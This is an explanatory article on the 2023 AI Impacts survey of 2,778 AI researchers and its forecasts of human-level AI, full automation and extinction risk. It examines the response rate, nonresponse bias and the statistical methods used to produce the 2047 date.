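# The 2023 Survey of 2,778 AI Researchers on the Future of AI

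## What was the 2023 survey and what did it ask?

For the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. All of them had published the year before at one of six leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, assuming science continued undisrupted. It gave the same chance that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply by 2116. The median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Seventy percent of respondents wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more than it did at the time.

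Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report these results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) and warn that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". Each number also depends on the definition used, and the two dates depend on the averaging method.

### Who ran it, who paid and when

AI Impacts is based in Berkeley, California. Katja Grace co-founded the group and leads its research, according to Time's 2024 profile *Katja Grace*. Nine people wrote the journal article on the survey. Five were at AI Impacts, two were independent, and the other two were Julia Fabienne Sandkühler, of the psychology department at the University of Bonn, and Jan Brauner, of the computer science department at Oxford.

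Most of the publicly recorded funding came from Open Philanthropy, which recommended a $345,000 grant to AI Impacts for the survey as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. Good Ventures' database entry for the grant, *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, dates the award to August 2023, two months before the survey went out. A good part of the grant probably went to the respondents, since AI Impacts offered each of them $50, or about $139,000 in total if all 2,778 accepted. The journal article also lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a funder, but the January 2024 preprint does not.

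The first invitations went out on October 11, 2023, and the survey closed on October 24, six days before President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The survey asked about extinction from AI, a subject that was already in the news. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and its more capable model GPT-4 in March 2023. That same month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Many prominent AI researchers signed one or both.

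The 2023 survey is the third in a series that AI Impacts has run with various collaborators since 2016. The second, in the summer of 2022, had 738 respondents. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of the fourth, from 2024. With 2,778 respondents, the 2023 survey is the largest of the four. Most of its questions repeat those of 2016 and 2022 word for word so that answers from different years are comparable. The 2022 survey closed on August 3, about four months before ChatGPT came out, so the 2022 and 2023 surveys happened to ask similar groups of researchers nearly the same questions before and after that release.

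### What the milestones mean

The date 2047 refers to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defined as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey asked respondents to ignore aspects of tasks "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as "being accepted as a jury member", to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

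This standard is demanding because HLMI has not arrived if people remain better or cheaper at even one ordinary task. A machine that operated on patients more skilfully than any surgeon but at ten times the cost would not meet it. But the machines don't have to be in use, so HLMI would not be delayed if hospitals kept their human surgeons out of habit or because the law required it. The assumption about science also makes 2047 a conditional date, since respondents were supposed to ignore the possibility that a war or some other disaster halts research.

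The date 2116 refers to full automation of labor (FAOL), which is reached when every occupation is fully automatable. An occupation is fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". As before, this definition concerns feasibility and includes the jury-member exception. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, and named a job they expected to be among the last to go. The FAOL question did not include the assumption about undisrupted science.

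Respondents also estimated when 39 narrower tasks would become feasible for AI. Of these, 32 were carried over from 2022 and seven were new. The tasks included folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee, writing a novel good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list, and solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics without human input. A task counted as feasible if a leading, well-funded lab could get an AI system to do it within a year of deciding to try. Respondents were told to ignore whether any lab would choose to.

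"Feasible" in this sense is a looser standard than the one for HLMI, because a task can be feasible even if a machine would cost more than human workers and nobody has built one that can do it. For example, folding laundry was feasible if a leading lab could have built a robot of the required skill with ten months' work. This makes some of the forecasts hard to check. A public demonstration is good evidence that a task was feasible by that date, but the lack of one proves little if no lab had a reason to try.

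### Two ways of asking about time

Every timing question came in two forms. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having been reached. In the fixed-years framing, they estimated the probability that it would be reached within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The HLMI question used 40 years instead of 50 because of a mistake in an earlier survey, which the researchers kept so that the results stayed comparable. Each respondent was randomly assigned one framing, with even odds, and saw it throughout.

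Asking both ways lets the researchers measure how much people's answers shift with the way a question is put, which psychologists call a framing effect. Someone who thinks HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 20 years can say so in either form. The shift was large, and as in 2016, the fixed-years form produced systematically later dates. The published forecasts combine answers to both forms.

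Whichever form of the question they got, respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Suppose someone gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. These answers are three points on a cumulative distribution, a curve that shows the probability that the milestone has been reached by each year. The curve can never fall, because a milestone reached by 2040 has also been reached by 2041.

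The researchers fitted such a curve to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves year by year into an aggregate forecast. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging call for judgment. The aggregate forecast gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. It gives a 10% chance of FAOL by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

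The "50% by 2047" figure for HLMI is an average of the probabilities respondents gave, so it doesn't mean that half of AI researchers expect HLMI by 2047. The average would be 50% if every respondent had given HLMI even odds of arriving by then, but also if half had been certain that it would and the other half certain that it would not. The actual answers varied widely, which the single date doesn't show.

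### Median and mean

For the questions about how good or bad the outcome would be, respondents gave plain probabilities, and the published summaries use medians and means. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size, and the mean is the ordinary average. If five people put the chance of a disaster at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is a little over 15%. The 60% answer pulls up the mean, but the median would be the same with any other answer above 5% in its place.

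The real answers are skewed in the same way. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for its most general extinction question. The median is closer to what a typical respondent thinks, while the mean also reflects how high the worried minority's estimates are. Neither is the "true" figure, so anyone quoting a number from the survey should say whether it is the median or the mean.

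For the question about the overall impact of HLMI, respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The mean answers were 23%, 29%, 21%, 18% and 9%, which add up to 100%. The medians were 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, which add up to only 75% because each is the middle answer for one outcome taken separately. Together, the five medians do not describe any single person's view.

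### Who answered which questions

To keep the survey short, the researchers gave each of the 2,778 participants a random selection of questions, so few questions went to everyone. They estimated a median completion time of 16 minutes. The table lists the main blocks of questions and the number of usable answers to each, using figures from Grace and colleagues and from AI Impacts.

| Question block | What respondents gave | Answers |
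|---|---|---|
| Arrival of HLMI | Three year–probability pairs | 1,714 |
| Full automation of labor, after questions on particular occupations | Three year–probability pairs | 774 |
| 39 tasks, four per person | Three year–probability pairs for each | About 250 per task |
| Whether AI would speed up its own progress explosively | Answers to one of three questions | 299, 298 and 282 |
| Eleven possible traits of AI systems in 2043 | Likelihood of each | 649 to 667 per trait |
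| Whether AI in 2028 could truthfully explain its decisions | Likelihood | 912 |
| Long-run impact of HLMI on humanity | Probabilities for five outcomes | 2,704 |
| Human extinction or disempowerment | A probability, for one of three wordings | 1,321, 661 and 655 |
| Eleven worrying scenarios over the next 30 years | Level of concern for each | 1,345 |
| An argument that advanced AI could pursue the wrong goals | Ratings of importance, value of work and difficulty | 1,322, 1,321 and 1,274 |
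| Priority of AI safety research | Less, the same or more | 1,329 |
| Preferred speed of AI progress | Slower, current or faster | 675 |
| Views on other people's concerns about AI | Ratings | 671 |

The survey also asked respondents whether progress in their own area had sped up, and how much more slowly AI would have advanced over the previous decade with half the funding, half the researcher effort, or less of some other input.

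Respondents were randomly assigned to date either HLMI or FAOL, so the two groups should have held much the same views to begin with. The 69-year gap between their answers, 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, must therefore come mostly from the questions. It does not mean that individual researchers contradicted themselves, since different people answered each question. The same reasoning applies to the three wordings on extinction, of which each respondent saw only one, and to the two framings of time.

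Fewer people answered the questions about an explosive speed-up of AI progress and about individual tasks, so those results are much less precise than the results on the overall impact of HLMI. When opinion divides about evenly, a percentage based on 300 answers has a margin of error of roughly six points either way, compared with about two points for the 2,704 answers on overall impact. These margins cover only chance variation among the people who responded, not any differences between them and the researchers who ignored the invitation, roughly 85% of those it reached.

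### Publication

The team preregistered the survey in October 2023, filing a public plan of the study and its analysis in advance. Readers can compare the plan with the published results to see whether the researchers chose their methods after looking at the answers. The University of Bonn's ethics committee approved the project. The full questionnaire and anonymized answers are public, so outsiders can redo the calculations.

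The results first appeared as a preprint in January 2024. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, which had also published the 2016 survey, received the manuscript on May 10, 2025, accepted it on August 8 and published it that October. The headline numbers did not change during peer review.

The journal version also differs from the preprint in other ways. It reports on the 2022 and 2023 surveys together, compares them at more length with other surveys and forecasts, and adds the second funder. It drops the label "alignment problem" from the questions about wrong goals and instead describes them as concerning the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that from a highly capable AI system "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Where the two versions disagree, the journal's figures take precedence because its text is later and has been reviewed.

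## Who answered, and do they represent AI researchers?

The 2,778 respondents were 15% of the researchers the invitation reached. They were fairly similar to non-respondents in traits that outsiders can look up, such as region and gender, although industry researchers and highly cited researchers were noticeably less likely to take part. It is harder to tell whether non-respondents had the same opinions about AI, because they didn't give them.

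### Whom the researchers invited

The team tried to contact everyone who published in 2022 at any of six venues. Five are conferences: NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning), ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations), AAAI (named after the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence) and IJCAI (the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence). The sixth is the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Most machine learning research appears at conferences, so choosing mainly conferences is less unusual than it would be in other sciences.

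The list of eligible people, which statisticians call a sampling frame, didn't require anyone to judge who counts as an expert. But a student with one co-authored paper was as eligible as the head of a large laboratory. The list also left out people at companies who don't publish their work, and specialists who publish elsewhere. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey left out conferences devoted to AI ethics, such as FAccT and AIES.

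In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London sampled from a broader group than AI Impacts did for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). They listed 165,226 people who had written AI-related papers on the preprint server arXiv and emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. The list included scientists in other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it, so the AI Impacts results describe a somewhat narrower group of "AI researchers".

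### The invitation and the $50

AI Impacts collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them (92%), searching their papers first and then other sources. The team put the addresses in random order and used the first 2,006 for a pilot, offering $50 to 1,003 people and nothing to the other 1,003.

The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team decided to pay everyone, including the unpaid group. Because payment was offered at random, it probably caused the difference. Larger payments may not raise the rate further. In the comments on her 2024 post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Katja Grace wrote that she had tried $100 the year before and "if anything it lowered the response rate".

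Payment can also change who answers. A researcher with no interest in forecasting might still spend 15 minutes on a survey for $50, which should reduce any overrepresentation of people with strong views. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this point in the same discussion, but added that payment could draw in more academics and junior staff. Respondents could take the reward as a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to one of 15 charities, though in some countries only the donation was available.

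Everyone else got an invitation on October 15 and reminders on October 17, 20, 22 and 23, the day before the survey closed. The pilot groups got five reminders. All had received an advance notice, and the team discussed concerns with researchers who wrote back.

The invitation emails were deliberately vague. They described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, but they named AI Impacts and the universities of Oxford and Bonn, and linked to earlier surveys in the series. A recipient who knew AI Impacts or followed the links could have guessed that some questions would concern extinction.

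### How many replied

The table shows how many people remained at each stage, from the list of names to the last page of the survey. The percentages are shares of the working email addresses.

| Stage | People | Share of working addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Names collected | About 21,800 | |
| Email addresses found | 20,066 | |
| Working addresses, after 1,607 emails bounced or failed | 18,459 | 100% |
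| Opened the survey | 3,270 | 18% |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 | 15% |
| Reached the end | 2,650 | 14% |

A 15% response rate is unremarkable for a survey this large. Grace and colleagues cite Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26% but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was around 10%. The 2023 survey had a clearly higher rate than the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, who offered no payment, whether we count people who started or responses analysed. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started their survey. The equivalent for the 2023 survey is 18%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* puts O'Donovan and colleagues' rate at 4%, which matches the 4,260 responses they analysed.

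However, a typical response rate is a weak defence of the survey. A commenter named lilly pointed out under Grace's post that leading medical journals such as *JAMA* ask for rates above 60%, because a survey with a low rate can be badly wrong even if most similar surveys have the same problem.

### How a low response rate can mislead

Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey have different views from people who don't. It equals the share of people who didn't answer times the difference between the two groups. Suppose 15% of people respond, and 40% of them hold some opinion, compared with 30% of non-respondents. The true share is then 0.15 × 40% + 0.85 × 30%, or 31.5%, so the survey overstates it by 8.5 percentage points.

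If respondents and nonrespondents had agreed, nonresponse would have caused no error, even at a response rate of 1%, so a low rate is not evidence of bias. But when 85% of people don't respond, the result is off by 85% of any difference between the two groups.

Nobody can directly observe how the views of respondents and non-respondents differ, so Grace and colleagues looked for signs of a difference in random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. They used public information to make their best guesses at each person's gender, region, number of citations, the year they began a PhD, and whether they worked in industry or academia.

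The largest gap was for people working in industry, who were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. For example, if they had made up 20% of non-respondents, they would have been about 12% of respondents. Women were 66% as common, but they made up only around one in ten of either group. Their small share limits how much their underrepresentation could shift the overall results, and it also means the 66% is based on a few dozen women in each sample.

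The researchers reported lower response rates for two other groups. Compared with everyone contacted, of whom 15% responded, authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond and people in Asia were 84% as likely. These figures imply response rates of roughly 10% and 13%. The lower rate among highly cited authors fits a guess by Mitchell, who told Scientific American that she had ignored her own invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work, and that she suspected the survey would attract more junior people.

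Gaps like these matter only if the groups also hold different views. Most of the traits had no statistically significant association with what respondents said about the arrival or outcome of HLMI, although women gave less extreme forecasts and people who had studied in Asia expected HLMI sooner. Pollsters often correct for such gaps by weighting, which here would mean giving somewhat more weight to answers from women and industry researchers. Joshua Blake asked for this in the comments on Grace's post but predicted that it would change little, and he was probably right about the traits in the check. But weighting cannot correct for a trait that nobody measured, and the worrying one is opinion about AI. If academics of the same age, country and gender disagreed about AI risk, and those on one side were more likely to answer, the check would not detect it.

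### Did worried researchers select themselves?

The usual objection to the survey's findings on extinction is that researchers who worry about AI were more eager to take part. In January 2024 a commenter, lilly, argued that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about risk, and that these researchers may never have opened the survey but would have answered it differently. The commenter thought bias was especially likely because the subject was "loaded", and suggested inviting a random 4,000 people and paying them more. Grace replied that the invitation had not been so specific about the topic, and asked why anyone's personal impression of the field should be less biased than the survey.

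Some people chose not to take part because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he declined after reading the questions because many came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, also disliked the focus on extinction, but he had already taken part, which he later regretted. Two cases can't show how common either reaction was.

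Grace answered the objection in AI Impacts' FAQ, published on October 31, 2025. Part of her answer is that very few people who started the survey left when they saw the extinction questions. Ninety-five percent of respondents reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it, excluding demographic, free-text and follow-up questions. Even the most-skipped question, on when the job of AI researcher could be automated, got answers from 90%. Grace also calculates that in a worst case, where the least concerned 5% dropped out and the least concerned 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question, the median answer would still be 5%.

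A further 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. They could see at most three pages before they had to answer a question, and only the third mentioned extinction. Even if all 492 left in protest, they were only 3% of the 15,681 people who had working addresses and did not respond. The other 97% never opened the survey, so if their opinions affected their decision not to respond, they must have been reacting to the emails or to what they already knew about the series.

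Grace thinks that effect was small. When she varied the logos on the 2022 invitations, including those of AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its concern about AI risk, response rates stayed at 8–9% before reminders. She cautions that this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the email at the same time. The 2023 emails linked to the abstract of the 2016 survey, which doesn't mention extinction, and to a page on the 2022 survey, which doesn't mention it until some way down.

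She concedes that AI safety researchers were probably more likely than others to respond, since some of them know the survey and are enthusiastic about it. But there were too few of them to produce the headline results. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would be developed, and 10.3% about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. For the second question, the survey form explained "a great deal" as "This has been a particular interest of mine".

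A rough calculation supports her. On the question about the long-run impact of HLMI, which nearly everyone answered, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction. Even if all of the 10.3% with a particular interest were in that group, the share among the remaining respondents would be 53%. Grace also reports that, on the direct questions about extinction, respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject gave the same 5% median as the whole sample.

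Grace is less sure how many people refused because they disapproved. In 2024 the team added a link for people to explain why they did not want to take part. Only 12 used it, and two of them cited consequences they feared from such research, including advocacy for slowing AI down. Grace says this tiny poll might suggest that about 10% of non-respondents refused for such reasons, though she doubts the figure is that high. If 10% did, and none of them would have given an extremely bad outcome even a 5% chance, the share of people giving it at least that chance would fall from 58% to 53%, assuming the other non-respondents resembled the respondents.

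The University College London survey can't settle whether the critics are right, because its question was too different. Only 3% of its respondents named existential risk when asked what one thing most worried them about AI, but someone can put a 5% chance on extinction and still worry more about misinformation, which is happening already. O'Donovan and colleagues also assume that their own respondents were to some extent self-selected.

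### How far could the numbers move?

Ordinary researchers with no special interest in AI safety may still have been slightly more likely to answer if they were uneasy about AI. Someone who expects AI to transform the world has more reason to open an email about "the future of AI progress" than someone who thinks the subject is hype, and might also give higher probabilities of disaster.

On the HLMI question, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, which is about 1,056 people if the percentage holds for the full 2,778. The share among all 18,459 researchers would be 6% if none of the 15,681 non-respondents would have said the same, and 91% if all of them would have. Narrowing that range requires a judgement about how strongly people's views affected their decision to answer.

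In a comment under Grace's post, Christiano estimated how much response bias could have affected the results. If worried researchers had been three times as likely to respond, he wrote, a published figure of 40% would really be about 20%. He found a threefold effect "implausibly large" given how the survey was presented. Response rates differed between demographic groups by a factor of about 1.5 at most, and he expected any effect of opinion to be about that large, which would put the true figure between 30% and 50%.

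If a share *q* of respondents hold a view, and people who hold it are *k* times as likely to respond as people who don't, then the true share is *q* / (*q* + *k*(1 − *q*)). The table applies this formula to the answers about an extremely bad outcome from HLMI.

| Assumption about participation | Share giving at least a 10% chance | Share giving at least a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| No non-respondent would give this answer | 6% | 9% |
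| People who would give it were 3 times as likely to respond | 17% | 31% |
| They were 1.5 times as likely to respond | 29% | 48% |
| They were equally likely to respond (the published result) | 38% | 58% |
| Everyone else was 1.5 times as likely to respond | 48% | 67% |
| Every non-respondent would give this answer | 91% | 94% |

Even if researchers who give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance were three times as likely to respond as their colleagues, they would still be a sizeable minority of the field. The claim that a *majority* give it at least a 5% chance fails once those researchers are about 1.4 times as likely to respond, and the median on this question then drops below 5%. That is a smaller effect than the gap in response the survey found for industry. But people in industry have ordinary reasons to skip a $50 survey, such as higher pay, and there is no equally obvious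 reason why views on extinction should affect response so much when the invitation did not mention the subject.

Comparisons within the survey are more reliable, as Christiano also noted. If worried people are overrepresented in the sample, they probably are for every question, which distorts the ranking of risks less than the level of concern about each.

A better estimate of the bias would require a new experiment. In the FAQ, Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 and measuring how the results change. If the higher payment brought in many reluctant researchers and their answers matched the rest, we would have much less reason to suspect that those who didn't respond think differently.

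## How were the answers combined into the forecast of 2047?

The researchers calculated the year 2047 from 1,714 people's answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They cleaned the answers, fitted a curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) used the same procedure for the 2016 survey. Other analysts have made some of the choices in this procedure differently, and a few of those choices move the date by decades.

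### Cleaning the answers

Respondents typed their answers into text boxes, so Grace and colleagues had to interpret some of them. For example, they turned "<20" into 20. When the question asked for a number of years, they treated any answer between 2000 and 3000 as a calendar year and subtracted 2023, so 2033 became 10.

The team replaced answers of "never" or "infinity" with 100,000,000 years. Dropping these answers would have removed some of the most sceptical respondents and made the forecast earlier. The exact number made no difference to the results, because an answer of a million years would also have implied almost no chance of the milestone arriving this century.

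The team removed 555 logically impossible answers from 206 people. For example, HLMI can't have a 30% chance of arriving within 10 years but only a 20% chance of arriving within 20 years.

A related mistake is harder to spot. Someone who gives 20%, 30% and 50% for the next 10, 20 and 50 years may have been dividing 100% among three periods, although the question asked for running totals. Those numbers rise, so they pass the first check. The team therefore removed answers that added up to 100% if the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere, which cost another 117 answers from 67 people. (A second passage in the journal article, carried over from the preprint, gives lower counts of 196 and 7 people for the two mistakes.)

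Another 568 answers were incomplete, and 116 lacked a usable number. Altogether the team excluded up to 1,356 of the 17,793 answers to timing questions, or just under 8%.

### One curve per person

Three answers don't give a probability for every year, so the researchers had to fill in the rest. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at 0% today and climb towards 100%. The probability that the milestone has arrived within *t* years is

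F(*t*) = ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx ÷ (Γ(k) θᵏ)

Two numbers determine the curve, the scale θ and the shape *k*. Doubling θ doubles the time the curve takes to reach any given probability. Raising *k* makes the curve stay low for longer before it climbs. Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%.

Suppose a respondent's answers pair the years *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃ with the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃. The fitting program looks for the *k* and θ that make this sum as small as possible:

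(F(*t*₁) − *p*₁)² + (F(*t*₂) − *p*₂)² + (F(*t*₃) − *p*₃)²

This method, called least squares, measures how far the curve is from each answer, squares those distances so that large ones count for more, and adds them up.

Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, but some respondents may think HLMI will never arrive, as Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) point out in *Forecasting AI Progress*. They fitted gamma curves to answers from a 2019 survey of AI researchers. For example, a respondent might put a 10% chance at 10 years and a 50% chance at 50 years, but answer "never" when asked when the chance will reach 90%. The best-fitting gamma curve passes through the first two points and reaches about 99% within three centuries, so it doesn't reflect the respondent's doubt that HLMI will ever arrive.

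### Averaging the curves

With *N* respondents, the aggregate forecast for each year is the ordinary average of their fitted probabilities:

A(*t*) = (F₁(*t*) + F₂(*t*) + … + F_N(*t*)) ÷ *N*

The published date is the year in which A(*t*) reaches 50%. Statisticians call this kind of average a mixture. If you picked one respondent at random and adopted that person's curve, A(*t*) would be your chance of seeing HLMI within *t* years.

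In this example, three invented respondents, Ana, Ben and Carla, estimate when the chance that HLMI has arrived will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The gamma curves in the table are close to the best fits, and each is within two percentage points of that respondent's answers.

| Respondent | Years until 10%, 50%, 90% | Shape and scale | Fitted chance at those years | Fitted chance within 19 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
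| Ana | 5, 20, 50 | 1.5 and 16.9 | 10%, 50%, 88% | 48% |
| Ben | 2, 7, 15 | 2 and 4.05 | 9%, 52%, 88% | 95% |
| Carla | 20, 50, 100 | 3 and 18.7 | 9%, 50%, 90% | 8% |
| Average | | | | 50% |

The average crosses 50% after about 19 years, which none of the three gave as an answer. Ben is nearly sure that HLMI will have arrived by then, Carla is nearly sure that it won't have, and Ana puts the odds close to even.

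Averaging the three 50% answers directly gives a longer time, about 26 years. Carla's answer of 50 years raises that average, and an answer of 500 would raise it further. That change would matter much less in the average of probabilities, because her probability at 19 years is already close to zero.

Averaging the years in the real answers would not give a useful forecast. Among people who gave a year for a 90% chance of HLMI, the mean answer was about 457,000 years, according to Adamczewski. Four "never" answers among the 875 people asked this form of the question would be enough to produce that figure.

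### The wording of the question moved the date by 17 years

The 875 people in the fixed-probabilities group gave years for set probabilities, as Ana, Ben and Carla did. Another 837 people were in the fixed-years group and gave probabilities for set years. The first group's average curve reaches 50% after 17 years, in 2040, and the second group's reaches it after 34 years, in 2057. People were assigned to the groups at random, so the gap must come almost entirely from the wording of the question.

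The raw answers show the same effect before any curve fitting. The table gives the median answer to each HLMI question, along with the 15th and 85th percentiles, which mark off the lowest and highest 15% of answers.

| Question | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 15 | 50 | 100 |
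| Chance within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |

The median respondent in the fixed-probabilities group expected even odds after 20 years. In the fixed-years group, the median probability for 20 years was only 30%, and it took 40 years to reach 50%. The 10% mark also came twice as late, at 10 years compared with five. (The three invented respondents have the median, 15th-percentile and 85th-percentile answers from the top half of this table, which is why their average comes out near the real group's 17 years.)

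The effect appears in forecasts for specific jobs as well as for HLMI. When asked for the year by which there was an even chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job, only about 15% of people named a date later than 2043. When others were asked for the probability by 2043, the median was 50%, so about half thought the job had no better than even odds of being automatable by then. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found that the fixed-probabilities form gave timelines 57% shorter than the fixed-years form.

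Grace, Salvatier and colleagues found no clear guidance in the research on forecasting about which form gives more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the two. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues again gave the two forms equal weight, and the combined curve reaches 50% after 24 years, in 2047. Using only one form would have made the headline date 2040 or 2057, depending on the form.

A footnote by Zhang and colleagues shows that the mistaken 40-year limit in the fixed-years question about HLMI dates from 2016. The question about full automation of labor (FAOL) went up to 50 years, so some of the raw answers about the two milestones can't be compared directly.

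The cut-off also affects the curve fitting. Up to half of the fixed-years group gave HLMI less than a 50% chance within 40 years, so the dates at which they would reach 50% depend on the shape of the gamma curve. The combined date for HLMI is more reliable, because it was 24 years away, well within the range the questions covered. The published date for FAOL, 2116, was 93 years away, but the fixed-years questions stopped at 50 years, where the median answer was only 10%. For the half of the sample asked those questions, the forecast for 2116 is an extrapolation.

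### Does the gamma curve distort the answers?

In December 2024, AI Impacts published Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 timing data. He tested the effect of each step of the analysis and wrote new open-source code, because the old analysis required someone to run notebooks by hand in an undocumented order. AI Impacts recommended his report in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and plans to use his code for future surveys.

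Adamczewski's first objection is that a gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, while each respondent gave three points. The curve can be made to pass through any two of the points but usually not all three, so it can differ from a person's answers even at the years they were asked about. He also notes that the earlier papers never justified choosing the gamma distribution, and he knows of no strong argument for it.

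Least squares makes some of these misfits worse. When a gamma curve can't match all three points, the method tends to match two closely and miss the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance (odds of 9 to 1) of arriving within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied odds of about 7,000 to 1.

Squared error treats this as a small mistake, because 90% and 99.99% are only ten percentage points apart. It would penalise a curve equally for giving 60% where the respondent said 50%. But the first mistake turns a person with real doubts into someone who is practically certain. Adamczewski prefers a measure called log loss, which for a stated probability *p* and a fitted probability *q* is

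−[*p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)]

added up over the three points. Even a perfect fit has some log loss. Above that minimum, the error in the 150-year example costs about 27 times as much as the error from 50% to 60%.

Adamczewski also fitted curves of his own design that pass through all three points exactly. These curves hardly affected the aggregate forecast, and neither did log loss or other standard families such as the Weibull distribution. He says he doesn't fully understand why, but most of the gamma fits were already acceptable, and the bad ones were off at the 10% or 90% point rather than in the middle.

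A cruder check also suggests that using gamma curves distorted the HLMI date little. In the fixed-years group, the mean probability of HLMI was 34.7% within 20 years and 54.6% within 40 years. A straight line between those two points reaches 50% after about 35 years, one year later than the result from the gamma curves.

### Mean or median?

The choice of average matters more. Researchers can combine curves by averaging the probabilities for each year, as the survey did, or by averaging the years for each probability. They can also use medians instead of means. Zhang and colleagues instead took the median of everyone's shape numbers and the median of everyone's scale numbers, and drew a single curve from those two medians. They cited evidence that this gives more accurate forecasts and is less sensitive to outliers. The table applies each method to the curves of Ana, Ben and Carla.

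| Method | Years until 10% | Years until 50% | Years until 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the probabilities (the survey's method) | 4 | 19 | 72 |
| Mean of the years | 9 | 26 | 56 |
| Median of the probabilities or the years | 5 | 20 | 53 |
| Median shape and median scale | 9 | 28 | 66 |

With only three people, the last method combines Ben's shape with Ana's scale and gives a later 50% date than any of the others. In the real 2019 data, Zhang and colleagues found their method and the mean of probabilities gave very similar 50% dates, although their method's curve was steeper.

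The mean of the probabilities gives the widest range in the example, from 4 to 72 years. It treats the disagreement between Ben and Carla as uncertainty about the date. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that averaging the years always gives a narrower forecast than averaging the probabilities. In that paper's tests on economists' forecasts of growth and inflation, the equivalent of averaging the years did better. But the economists weren't answering "never", and a few such answers make averaging the years unusable for the AI survey.

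Adamczewski also considered the geometric mean of odds, which gives extreme predictions more weight. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the second person instead says 0.1%, which is ten times less likely, the ordinary mean only falls to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. However, this method doesn't work on the survey data, because so many fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100% in any given year, and a single such value can determine the result.

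The remaining option was the median, which gives the same curve whether one takes the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. Adamczewski believed this was probably a theorem but hadn't found a proof. Hora, Fransen and colleagues (2013) had already shown in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* that the two are equivalent under certain conditions. They also found that when the experts are independent and individually well calibrated, the median is better calibrated than the mean of probabilities, meaning that its probabilities are closer to how often things happen.

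AI researchers probably don't meet that condition. They read the same papers and follow the same news, so their errors are likely related. And two randomly chosen groups whose answers differ by a factor of two can't both be well calibrated.

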